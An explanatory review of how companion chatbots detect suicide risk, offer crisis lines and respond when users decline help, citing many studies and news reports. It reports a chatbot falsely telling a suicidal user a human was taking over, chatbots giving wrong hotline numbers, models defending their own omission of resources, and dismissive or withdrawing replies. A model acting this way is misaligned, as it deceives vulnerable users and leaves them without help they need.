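### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector much more accurate than the classifier McBain and colleagues used can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose again that there are a million users, of whom an illustrative 0.15% are at risk, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of users at risk) and a specificity of 99% (it leaves 99% of the others unflagged).

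| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are at risk. The detector is still very informative, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average user.

Catching more of the people at risk would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. Even with a sensitivity of 100%, it would be only 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would increase it to 57%, because nine-tenths of the false alarms would disappear. Higher prevalence would have a similar effect. If 1% of a companion app's users were at risk, about 48% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

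Test results can therefore be very misleading. The combined system that Song and colleagues built was right in about 96% of its flags when half the posts were suicidal. If 0.15% of posts were suicidal and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its flags would be right.

The calculation also assumes that the detector judges each user once, but companion apps may scan every message. If each harmless message had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a user who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster around particular users, such as people who write horror stories or joke about death. A protocol should therefore take the whole conversation into account before any intrusive step.

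### How much evidence each response needs

A 12% chance of being right is too low for some responses and more than enough for others. Let p be the probability that the user is at risk. Acting brings a benefit B if they are and a cost C if they are not. The expected benefit of acting is pB, and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Acting is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the rule is to act when

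p > C/(B + C)

The threshold is low when a false alarm does little harm compared with the benefit of helping someone who is at risk. Nobody has measured B and C for companion chatbots, so the values below only illustrate how the rule works.

| Response | Benefit if right (B) | Cost if wrong (C) | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Crisis banner | 95 | 5 | 5% |
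| Alert to another person | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If the companion asks about suicide when the user is not at risk, the moment is slightly awkward, but the companion can put it right in its next sentence. A crisis banner shown by mistake is harder to take back because it comes from the product instead of the character, and it may make the user feel watched. If banners appear too often, users may also stop reading them and miss one when they need it.

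Alerting another person, such as a trusted contact, can reveal a secret the user never agreed to share. If that person is abusive, the alert could put the user in danger. In an emergency, an alert could still do more good than a question or banner, but the company needs much stronger evidence before sending one without the user's agreement.

With these values, the 12% chance from the example would justify a question and a banner but not an alert. The order of the question and the banner is debatable, because some users might find a direct question more intrusive than a banner they can ignore. But the user's answer to a question also improves the next decision.

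Suppose the companion asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and 70% of those at risk say yes, along with 2% of the others. These rates are invented for illustration. About 945 users at risk and 200 others would then say yes, so the probability of risk among those who say yes would be about 83%, high enough to justify a much stronger response. Among those who say no, it would fall to about 4%, which is still more than 25 times the average. A companion should therefore ease off after a "no" but keep in mind the signs that led it to ask.

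The same rule favours withholding dangerous information even when the evidence of risk is fairly weak. A user who asked the job-loss question for an innocent reason would lose very little if the chatbot declined to answer and asked how they were.

The rule works only if p is reasonably accurate. Developers should check whether about one in ten of the users to whom the detector assigns a 10% chance of being at risk actually are. This is difficult because the company rarely learns whether users who left the conversation were at risk.

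### Whether asking about suicide causes harm

The low threshold for asking about suicide is justified only if asking is safe. Many people fear that mentioning suicide could put the idea into someone's head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members feared that research on suicide might increase the risk to participants.

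The evidence contradicts this fear. The best-known review, by Dazzi and colleagues in 2014, covered adults and adolescents, including groups at high risk, and found no study in which asking about suicidal thoughts led to a statistically significant increase in them. Later reviews reached similar conclusions. The one that describes the ethics survey concludes that discussing suicide with patients often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts, and it cites a small study in which 17 of 20 people with bipolar disorder did not find the discussion distressing.

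A companion might have to ask more than once. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed people who answered repeated surveys about their suicidal thoughts over four weeks. Answering more surveys was not associated with worse suicidal thoughts, and in the first two weeks it was associated with slightly milder ones. A few participants gave negative feedback, so a chatbot should ask again when it has a reason to, rather than on a fixed schedule.

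Asking about suicide also finds people whom listening alone would miss. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested how well language models could judge people's need for support from their written answers. Adding an explicit question about suicide significantly improved the results, because the answers to the other questions left out much of this information. Part of the improvement comes from the study's design, because the psychotherapists whose judgments were compared with the models' rated each person's need for support immediately after assessing their suicidality.

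These studies mostly involved patients and research volunteers, who had reason to expect questions about suicide. Someone using a companion chatbot may be in the middle of a fantasy story and find such a question jarring. The question is unlikely to make them suicidal, but they may feel watched or avoid the subject in future. The companion can make these reactions less likely by explaining which of the user's words prompted the question.

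*How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* builds on earlier evidence that the way doctors phrase a question biases the answer. "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" invites a "no", while "Are you thinking about suicide?" leaves both answers open and is harder to misunderstand.

Even a well-worded question will miss some people at risk. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. A denial should lower the companion's estimate of the risk but can't rule out suicide.

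### Three replies to the same sentence

On Tuesday, a user told the companion that their sister was paying their rent and that they were ashamed of it. They later said, "I won't be a problem much longer." The user has never mentioned suicide.

A companion could easily miss the risk while being kind. It might reply, "You could never be a problem to me! Shall we get back to our story?" This contradicts the user's feeling of being a burden without asking what is about to change. It also reassures them only that the companion values them, when the painful relationship is with their sister.

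An overreacting product might say that the user appears to be planning suicide, end the conversation and message their sister. The evidence so far is one ambiguous sentence and some shame about money. If the user is only moving to a cheaper flat, the product has revealed a private conversation for no reason. If they are suicidal, it has given their sister another worry, which may confirm their belief that they are a burden, and it has stopped talking to them after they chose to confide in it.

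An adequate reply could keep the character's usual voice and still ask directly about suicide: "On Tuesday you told me how bad you feel about your sister paying your rent. When people say they won't be a problem much longer, they're sometimes thinking about suicide. Are you?" The companion explains why it is asking, uses the word "suicide" and lets the user answer either way. It should wait for the answer before returning to the story.

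If the user says they have found a job and can start paying their sister back, the companion can congratulate them and ask about the job. If they joke or change the subject, their meaning is still unclear. The companion should say it would like to come back to the question, and be careful with any request that could be dangerous for someone at risk. If they say they are thinking about suicide, it should ask whether they intend to act on these thoughts, whether they have a plan and whether anyone is with them.

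## Whether offering a crisis line helps, and how to offer it

Suppose the user who said they wouldn't be a problem much longer tells the companion that they are thinking about suicide. They have no plan and don't mean to act tonight, but they are alone. Most products would now offer a crisis line.

Offering a crisis line can help people only if contacting one helps them and the offer makes them more likely to do it. Researchers know much more about people who called than about people who saw the number and didn't call.

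### What happens to people who contact a line

Callers to crisis lines usually feel better by the end of the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of telephone lines in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Lebanon. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call.

These results are weaker than they look, because people tend to call when they feel at their worst. Acute suicidal feelings often ease within hours or days, so many callers would have improved anyway. To measure the effect of the call itself, researchers would need to compare callers with similar people who didn't call, and they can't ethically turn people away to create that group.

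Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies published before 988 existed. They rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias and concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness is lacking. Many left out the callers at the highest immediate risk. Only three covered online chat and none covered text messages, a serious gap for people who would rather type than talk.

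Only two of the 33 studies were randomised, and neither compared calling with not calling. In the stronger one, Madelyn Gould and colleagues randomised the order in which centres in the US lifeline network received a training course for counsellors. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken the course. This suggests that what the counsellor does makes a difference.

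The quality of calls also varies. Monitors who listened to 1,431 US calls in 2003 and 2004 found that about half of callers were never asked whether they were thinking of suicide. About 16% of calls fell below minimum standards, and in four of them the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. A smaller Californian study from 2014 found that counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Developers should therefore check the quality of the lines their chatbots recommend.

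There is less evidence on 988 itself. In *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) estimated how many people used the service between its launch in July 2022 and December 2024, but we can't tell from usage whether those people became safer. A companion can truthfully say that many callers feel less distressed afterwards, but it can't promise that a call will keep someone alive.

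### Whether showing a number leads people to call

The closest large-scale evidence comes from search engines. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes an advertisement shown for 16 days in 2019 to people in the United States who searched for terms related to suicide. The advertisement led to a page with a link to the national crisis line.

| Stage | Number | Share of times the ad appeared |
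|---|---|---|
| Ad appeared | 16,505 | 100% |
| Someone clicked on it | 664 | 4.02% |
| Someone called the line from the page | 101 | 0.61% |

At $13.57 a call, the ad is a cheap way to reach people. Google also shows its own crisis banner for some searches, so some of these callers may have skipped the banner before clicking the ad. Onie and colleagues point out that web users often ignore anything that looks like a banner. They also cite US reports that crisis banners have in some cases raised calls to the line by 10%.

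The 0.61% is not the share of suicidal people who called, because one person could see the ad several times and some searchers were probably students or worried relatives. Some callers would also have found the number without the ad, and the study had no comparison group of similar searchers who didn't see it.

Onie and colleagues did randomise people in a second campaign, in Australia in 2022, but only to compare two kinds of support page. People who clicked on the ad saw either a general page or one designed for their age group. About 25% of clicks to the general page led to some engagement, such as opening a list of services or staying for more than two minutes, compared with about 21% for the age-specific pages. Tailoring by age alone didn't seem to help.

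People whose searches openly expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on the ad less often (3.5%) than people searching for help (6.3%). But once they reached the page, they engaged with it about as often (31% and 30%). This suggests that much of the difficulty is getting someone in crisis to take the first step.

A 2019 trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a way to make people more likely to use a crisis service after being referred to one. On Koko, an online peer-support platform, a classifier identified users who seemed to be in crisis. Some received an ordinary referral. Others also went through a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using a crisis service and responded to each concern. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service afterwards.

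That increase is relative. If 10 in every 100 people would have contacted a service after an ordinary referral, about 12 would have after the longer exchange. The trial also relied on people's own reports and didn't show that they were safer. It is still the best reason to think a chatbot should talk about the user's doubts instead of repeating the helpline number. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, repeated suggestions alone led nobody to a helpline.

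### Why people avoid crisis lines

A crisis line number solves only the problem of not knowing whom to call. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a model in which people drop out at four stages on the way to psychiatric care: recognising the problem, disclosing it, getting a referral and gaining access to care. Stigma, cost, waiting lists, distrust of institutions and fear of a forced hospital stay can stop someone at any stage.

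Some people, like Anna in the interviews by Siddals and colleagues, have already tried a crisis line and found it didn't help. Studies of call quality make such accounts believable. Even at accredited Californian centres, counsellors put an average of 7% of callers on hold, and at one centre they put 26% on hold.

Shame can also make calling a crisis line harder than talking to a chatbot. Someone who feels like a burden may think a counsellor's time should go to someone in greater need. Others dislike the telephone or live with people who would overhear the call.

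A companion can respond to most of these concerns truthfully, if it asks what they are.

| Concern | What the companion can say |
|---|---|
| Police or a forced hospital stay | Responders may call emergency services if they think the danger is imminent. The user can begin by asking how the line decides this. |
| An earlier bad call | That sounds discouraging. A different counsellor, or a different line, may be better. |
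| Being a burden | Talking to people who feel like this is what the line is for. |
| Dislike of the telephone | 988 also accepts texts and online chats. |
| Not being "suicidal enough" | The line is open to people in any mental health crisis, including those with no plan. |

The companion shouldn't promise that the police will never come, because it can't know that. The promise might persuade the user to call, but if the police did come, the user would have good reason to distrust both the companion and the crisis line.

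Users also complain about how chatbots present the number. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user says that automatic hotline messages increase their distress and anger, and appear even when the user is describing their past and not asking for help. This is one unverified anecdote and can't show how common the reaction is, but it resembles what users told Siddals et al. and Tang et al.

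The user suggests softer wording, better recognition of autobiographical context and a setting to turn the messages off. Softer wording has little downside. An off switch is riskier, since someone could turn the messages off when they feel well and later need the number. A product could instead let users reduce repeated messages while keeping a crisis button on the screen.

### How often chatbots offer a line

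According to the summary of an October 2026 TIME story, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. This seems hard to reconcile with tests in which nearly every leading assistant mentions a crisis line.

The story's description fits *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI data company Scale AI that tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and, for each conversation, agreed on about ten specific things a good reply should do. A panel of three AI models then judged whether each reply did them.

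In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every requirement for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one requirement about resources. Even the best model did so in 15.9%. These figures don't show that a third of suicidal users never received a crisis number.

Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations. In 94.5% of them, the model had suggested some way to reach human help, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or an emergency service. It suggested no way to reach a person in the other 5.5%, or about 2% of recognised crises (5.5% of 35.3%). Most of the other failures involved advice that was incomplete or too general.

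DistressBench's scores were also lower because its judges gave credit only for the final reply in longer conversations. In 21% of the incomplete multi-turn cases, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. MIRROR-Eval counted a crisis referral anywhere in the conversation, and general assistants made one in most of theirs. The same behavior could therefore score well in MIRROR-Eval and badly in DistressBench.

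Testing whether a chatbot gives any referral is useful because every user needs at least one way to reach a person. A more detailed test is also useful because only it would show that the chatbot gave the same list to people who may need different services, such as a teenager who is afraid to go home and a widow who can't sleep.

The detailed test also has a weakness, because longer replies have more chances to meet its requirements. The model with the highest overall score wrote the longest replies. Their median length was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and few people in a crisis want to read that much. After a simple adjustment for length, this model fell from first place to seventh, though the adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a service or helping with a safety plan takes space.

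Rein and colleagues also showed each model its own reply alongside one that met a requirement its own had missed. The models usually preferred their own. When the requirement concerned resources, 39.4% of their explanations defended leaving it out. Developers would have to decide what a good referral contains and train the models to provide it, because better detection of risk won't fix this problem.

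All of this concerns general-purpose models. The companions in MIRROR-Eval seldom made crisis referrals, even when the user had a plan. For many companions, failing to make a referral is still a bigger problem than making it badly.

### Whether the number works where the user lives

A number for the wrong country may be worse than none, because the user has gathered the courage to call and reaches nobody. In December 2025, Robert Hart, a reporter at The Verge in London, told several chatbots that he had been struggling and was having thoughts of hurting himself, then asked for a crisis line number. He reports in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* that only ChatGPT and Gemini gave him correct British numbers the first time.

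Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek pointed him to US crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to answer, then offered services in Florida after he removed the reference to self-harm. Meta said this was a technical fault and that it had fixed it. Grok declined to engage but named an international suicide-prevention association, and at times encouraged him to pay for a subscription.

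Replika gave the strangest reply. The new character ignored what he had said, told him it liked its name and asked how he had come up with it. When he repeated the request, it referred him to British services and offered to stay with him while he reached out. The second reply was close to what a good companion should say, but a real user might not have asked twice.

This was one reporter using one message, and several of the companies have changed their products since. But other tests have found similar problems. A study of 29 chatbots, most of them designed for mental health, used messages based on the Columbia scale. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* says that the biggest problem was failure to give correct emergency numbers, and that nearly half the chatbots responded inadequately. Futurism found in late 2025 that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, often gave wrong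 hotline numbers to testers who posed as suicidal.

A language model can produce a wrong phone number as fluently as a right one. The companion's developer should keep a checked directory of crisis services and have the software insert the number from it, while the model writes the rest of the message in character. The developer should also test the directory regularly, because lines close and change their hours.

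The product also has to identify the user's country. ChatGPT and Gemini gave different numbers when Hart used software that made him appear to be somewhere else, so they could give the wrong number to someone who uses such software every day. Experts told Hart that if a chatbot doesn't have the user's location, it should ask for it before giving a number. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at a company that supports students, recommended offering a few local options with links to text, phone or chat. She warned that people in acute distress may give up if they have to search for the right service themselves.

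### Connecting the user to a person

A warm handoff would remove some of this work. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which it was significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In that setting, one professional could introduce the young person to a colleague. The research doesn't show that a chatbot can do the same, or that users would accept it in the middle of the night.

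A companion could still use parts of the method by opening a text conversation with 988 at the user's request, helping them write the first message and remaining available until they say that somebody has replied. This would reduce the effort, but the user would still have to press send. A fuller handoff would need an agreement with a crisis service, enough staff to answer, and a secure way to pass on whatever the user had agreed to share.

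Direct outreach by a clinician goes further, but the Sona study found that even this often fails to reach people. A protocol can't treat a handoff as complete just because the software has sent an alert or opened another window.

Some chatbots have reportedly told users they were being transferred to a human when they were not. CNN reported in November 2025 on a lawsuit by the parents of a 23-year-old man who had died by suicide. According to the report, ChatGPT told him that a human was taking over the conversation, but when he asked about this, it said it couldn't arrange it. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that offered such a transfer in early 2026.

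Falsely telling a user that a counsellor is about to join is more dangerous than an unhelpful reply. A user who believes it may wait instead of calling, and may take the silence that follows as proof that nobody cares. The software can check whether a person has actually joined and block any sentence announcing a transfer if nobody has. If the companion can only open a link, it should tell the user that.

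### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Some users may be more willing to hear from a friend than to call a stranger. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults choose someone the company may alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

1. The user adds one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept.
3. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
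4. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

The message ChatGPT sends to a trusted contact gives the general reason for concern and encourages the contact to check in. It links to advice on handling the conversation but includes nothing from the chat. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* reproduces a sample message explicitly stating that the person discussed suicide. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the feature works only on personal accounts.

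A mistaken alert does much less harm if the user has chosen the contact and agreed to alerts in advance. The earlier illustration put the benefit of a correct alert and the harm of a mistaken one both at 100, which gave a threshold of 50%. With the user's agreement, the harm might fall to 25, and the threshold would then be 25/(100 + 25), or 20%. Human review also removes some false alarms before anyone outside the company hears of them.

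But the feature helps only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) examines how ChatGPT tells users about it. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, and her editor had never received a notice about it. A colleague new to ChatGPT saw no mention of it when creating an account. When asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT said it didn't see one and suggested that it belonged to another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

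OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work with voice conversations. It said ChatGPT may suggest the feature when someone who is typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

A crisis is a bad time to set up a feature that depends on another person accepting an invitation. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that companies should ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they would be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she had run, people who have lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

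The people who most need a contact may be the least willing to name one. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR she wasn't sure a chatbot could help someone get past the feeling of being a burden.

Users may also say less if they know their words could reach their sister or a friend. OpenAI warns users before sending an alert, which is fair to them but gives them a chance to take back what they said. An hour is also a long time to wait for a review if the danger is immediate, so the chatbot still has to recommend emergency services in the meantime.

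A companion could introduce the idea more naturally than ChatGPT did. In the first week, the character could ask whom the user would want to hear from on a very bad night, and explain what the company would send that person. If the user says no, the companion could ask again some months later. It shouldn't choose a contact from the user's stories and add them itself, because a sister who pays the user's rent, for example, may be the person they trust most or the one they least want to find out.

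### Three ways to offer the same number

In the running example, the user is in the United States, has suicidal thoughts but no plan, and is alone. The shortest offer a companion could make is, "You can call or text 988." This is accurate and may be enough for someone who has already decided to get help, but it gives everyone else no reason to call and no idea what would happen if they did.

A companion could make things worse by adding a few more words: "I'm not able to talk about this. Please contact 988. Take care of yourself!" The number is the same, but the companion now seems to be using it to get rid of the user. Ateev Mehrotra, who worked on the earlier study by McBain and colleagues, told Fortune that chatbots had mostly put the problem "right back on the person". A user who already feels like a burden may conclude that even the companion is tired of them. This reply would still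 pass most tests for a referral.

A better offer might be: "Thank you for telling me. I'm an AI, so I can't sit with you, but I don't want you to be alone with this tonight. Would you text 988 with me? A trained person will ask what's going on and whether you're safe. You may have to wait a little. If they think you're in immediate danger, they might send help, and you can ask them about that at the start. Your first message could be, 'I'm thinking about suicide and I feel like a burden to my sister.' I'll be here while you write to them and afterwards."

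This reply honestly explains the referral by saying that a chatbot can't be there in person. It describes what the user can expect, including the possibility that worries many people most. The suggested message uses the user's own concern, so they don't have to work out how to begin. The promise to stay makes clear that accepting help won't end the conversation, and the companion has to keep that promise whether or not the user texts the line.

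It is also about as long as an offer should be. If the user seems overwhelmed, the companion could ask only whether the user would text 988 with it, and explain the rest once they answer. If the user has a plan and means to act on it soon, the companion should drop the explanation, urge them to contact emergency services or 988 at once, and ask who nearby could come over.

The evidence for the longer offer comes from the Koko trial and users' comments about dismissive messages. Neither that trial nor the Google campaigns compared such wordings in a companion chatbot. *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* compared search ads with and without explicit mention of suicide. But the two versions ran about five months apart in 2022, without randomisation, so any difference could also be due to the time of year or other changes in who was searching.

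A companion company could run a randomized trial without withholding help from anyone. Every user at risk would receive the correct crisis line number and would be randomly assigned one of two wordings that clinicians considered safe. If 5% of users contacted a line after one version and 7% after the other, a large app could recruit the roughly 2,200 users per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

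The company should count people who reached someone, since a tap on a link may lead to a queue or a dead number. It should also ask them the next day how they are and whether talking to the line helped. If one wording brought many more people to the line, researchers could compare how the groups shown each wording fared over the following weeks. That would provide some of the randomised evidence on crisis lines that studies of callers can't.

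## Continuing support after the user declines help

When a companion offers to help a user text 988, the user may reply, "No thanks, I'd rather talk to you." Protocol designers should expect this answer because people with more severe suicidal thoughts tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern called help negation. The users who most need a crisis line may therefore be the most likely to decline it.

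### Why people refuse

*Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation* (Wilson and Deane, 2010) surveyed 302 Australian university students. Those with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to seek help from family, friends or professionals, and more inclined to seek no help at all. This link appeared even at levels of suicidal thinking below the clinical range, and depressive symptoms strengthened it for friends and family. But the survey measured only intentions, and it can't show which came first, since people who confide in nobody may also develop worse suicidal thoughts.

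A companion needs to know why the user is refusing. Wilson, Deane and Ciarrochi studied 269 Australian high-school students in *Can Hopelessness and Adolescents' Beliefs and Attitudes About Seeking Help*. Students' beliefs and attitudes about professional help explained why those with suicidal thoughts were more reluctant to see a professional, but hopelessness didn't explain why they were less willing to seek help. This is mildly encouraging, because a companion can ask about a belief and sometimes correct it, whereas hopelessness is much harder to reduce in one conversation.

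A companion can't assume that someone who refuses a crisis line will be willing to call a friend instead, because shame can make any kind of help harder to accept. *Internalized Stigma and Help-Seeking Across Problems and Targets* found that people with more internalised stigma were less willing to seek help for suicidal thinking from family, friends or professionals. Stigma didn't reduce their willingness to see a professional for ordinary emotional problems.

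Others may have asked for help before and not received it. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* suggests that such experiences may make professional help seem futile. According to the website Speaking of Suicide (2025), some people keep their intentions secret because they don't want anyone to stop them. "I'd rather talk to you" could mean that the user feels comfortable with the companion or that they don't want to tell anyone who could intervene, so the companion has to ask.

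### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

Most safety tests check only whether a chatbot offers help, not what it does after the user declines. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies.

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels: passive ideation, active ideation, or some intention to act.
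2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user declined again each time the chatbot repeated the recommendation, up to ten times.
3. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or the user had refused ten times, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history.

The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Any suggestion to contact a person or service counted, even a passing remark that 988 is always available.

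The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% they did so in the first reply. Their persistence after the user declined varied widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only 0.01. In at least half of their conversations, eight chatbots stopped suggesting outside help at the first refusal. A referral still appeared after the tenth refusal in 27.4% of all conversations. The companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

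Persistence alone is a poor guide to how well a chatbot supported the user, as three of the chatbots show.

| Behaviour | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urged outside help* | 99.9% | 94.5% | 2.6% |
| Asked about the user's safety* | 2.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Offered to keep talking* | 0.7% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Acknowledged its own limits* | 90.2% | 40.4% | 1.3% |
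| Asked about barriers to getting help* | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Referred the user again after the change of subject | 99.3% | 89.3% | 76.0% |

*Share of replies after a refusal. The last row is a share of conversations.

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept directing the user to other help, but it almost never asked whether they were safe or offered to go on talking. For someone who has just said they don't want to talk to anyone else, this is close to ending the conversation each time. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in the conversation and always asked about safety, but it rarely urged the user to involve another person.

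Claude Opus 5.5 returned to a referral in 76% of conversations after the subject changed, so Claude's score of 0.01 does not mean it gave up on outside help altogether. The script changed the subject as soon as a reply contained no referral, so a chatbot that would have raised it again one turn later would still have scored zero. Claude's percentages also come from about 150 replies, nearly all to the first refusal, whereas Gemini's come from roughly 1,500.

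GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to a good response than either, because it kept recommending help, checked on the user and offered to continue. But like most of the others, it hardly ever asked why the user was refusing. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what stood in the way in only 173 of them (2.0%). GLM 5.3 asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies after a refusal. The question would have followed naturally from two of the scripted refusals, "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this" and "No one has or will understand me".

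This is a serious omission, because more people in the Koko trial used a crisis service after a short exchange about what might stop them from using one. Talking about barriers doesn't guarantee that people will seek help, though. Nepal and colleagues cite a review in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour.

### Severity and newer versions

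A chatbot should be more persistent in offering help when the user intends to act on suicidal thoughts. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots kept offering help through only 1.26 more refusals when the user disclosed intent than when the user disclosed passive ideation. Intent had a larger effect after the change of subject, when chatbots made another referral in 68.4% of conversations with intent, compared with 40.0% of those with passive ideation. But in nearly a third of the conversations with intent, the chatbot discussed the new subject, the Middle Ages, and never mentioned outside help again.

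In all five model lines with two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's two lines, by about half. It was already close to zero in both Claude lines, and it fell only slightly from near the maximum in the Gemini line.

The data don't show why the decline occurred. Developers may have reduced repetition because users complained about it, or the decline may be a side effect of other training. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Luna, still asked about safety in 99.2% of its replies after a refusal, so the decline in OpenAI's case wasn't simply a matter of ignoring the user's risk. The model urged outside help in 78.1% of those replies and asked about barriers in none.

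Nepal and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces, not companion apps. The models had no standing instructions, persona or memories of earlier conversations, so consumer products may behave differently. The simulated user never softened or changed their mind, though a real person might. A language model coded what the replies contained, and one person checked its coding of 100 of them.

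Companions could well do worse. In MIRROR-Eval, they seldom made even a first referral. A character designed as a devoted partner may also readily agree when the user writes, "you're the only one I can actually talk to", as in the script's second refusal.

### How persistent a companion should be

No study has established how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. Help negation is a reason to persist, since a chatbot that accepted every refusal would give up soonest on some of the people at greatest risk. But sending the same sentence ten times may only convince the user that the chatbot isn't listening, and a user who gives up on it may turn to another app or to nobody.

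Repeating an offer makes most sense when something has changed, such as when the companion has learned what the user is afraid of, the danger has increased, or a few hours have passed. Someone who felt unable to talk to a stranger at 1 a.m. may be willing to text one later that morning.

When the user has a plan and intends to act soon, the companion should briefly recommend emergency help in every reply and keep asking who could be with them. It can accept the user's wish to keep talking, but not a decision to face immediate danger alone.

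In the study *Receiving support for mental health problems from family and friends*, people reported what their helpers had done and how this had affected their search for professional help. The more recommended actions a helper had taken, the more the person felt the support had led them to a doctor or mental health professional. There was no such correlation for actions that experts advise against. The association was medium-sized for the questions about how helpers responded to reluctance. These are people's memories of support from humans, so they don't show that the same actions would work for a chatbot.

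### When the chatbot withdraws

A chatbot can also gradually become less engaged in the conversation after a user declines help. Judd and colleagues tested this with 43 US therapists and trainees, who played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a recent loss or a past attempt, with one in each message. The therapists worded the disclosures themselves and labelled each reply from OLMo-2-32b, producing 829 labelled replies in July 2025.

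OLMo invited the client to say more in only 14% of its replies. It was about one-sixth as likely to do so by the seventh message as at the start. When the seventh message disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

In these replies, OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, and it became more likely to name the risk as the client disclosed more. But someone who has just revealed a suicide attempt might still conclude that the chatbot wanted them to stop talking, and a test that looked only for empathy and a referral would have missed this problem.

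Every message added one risk factor, so OLMo might have stopped inviting further talk because the conversation was longer rather than because the risk was higher. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, with five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

Current chatbots seem less likely to withdraw in this way. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. The exceptions were two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.7, the three most persistent chatbots. However, the user had explicitly asked to keep talking, which makes the offer easier.

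A chatbot can also keep talking with the user but stop being helpful. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma in which patients deliberately revisit painful memories. They also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts. The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's feelings, but in the most severe trauma scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness.

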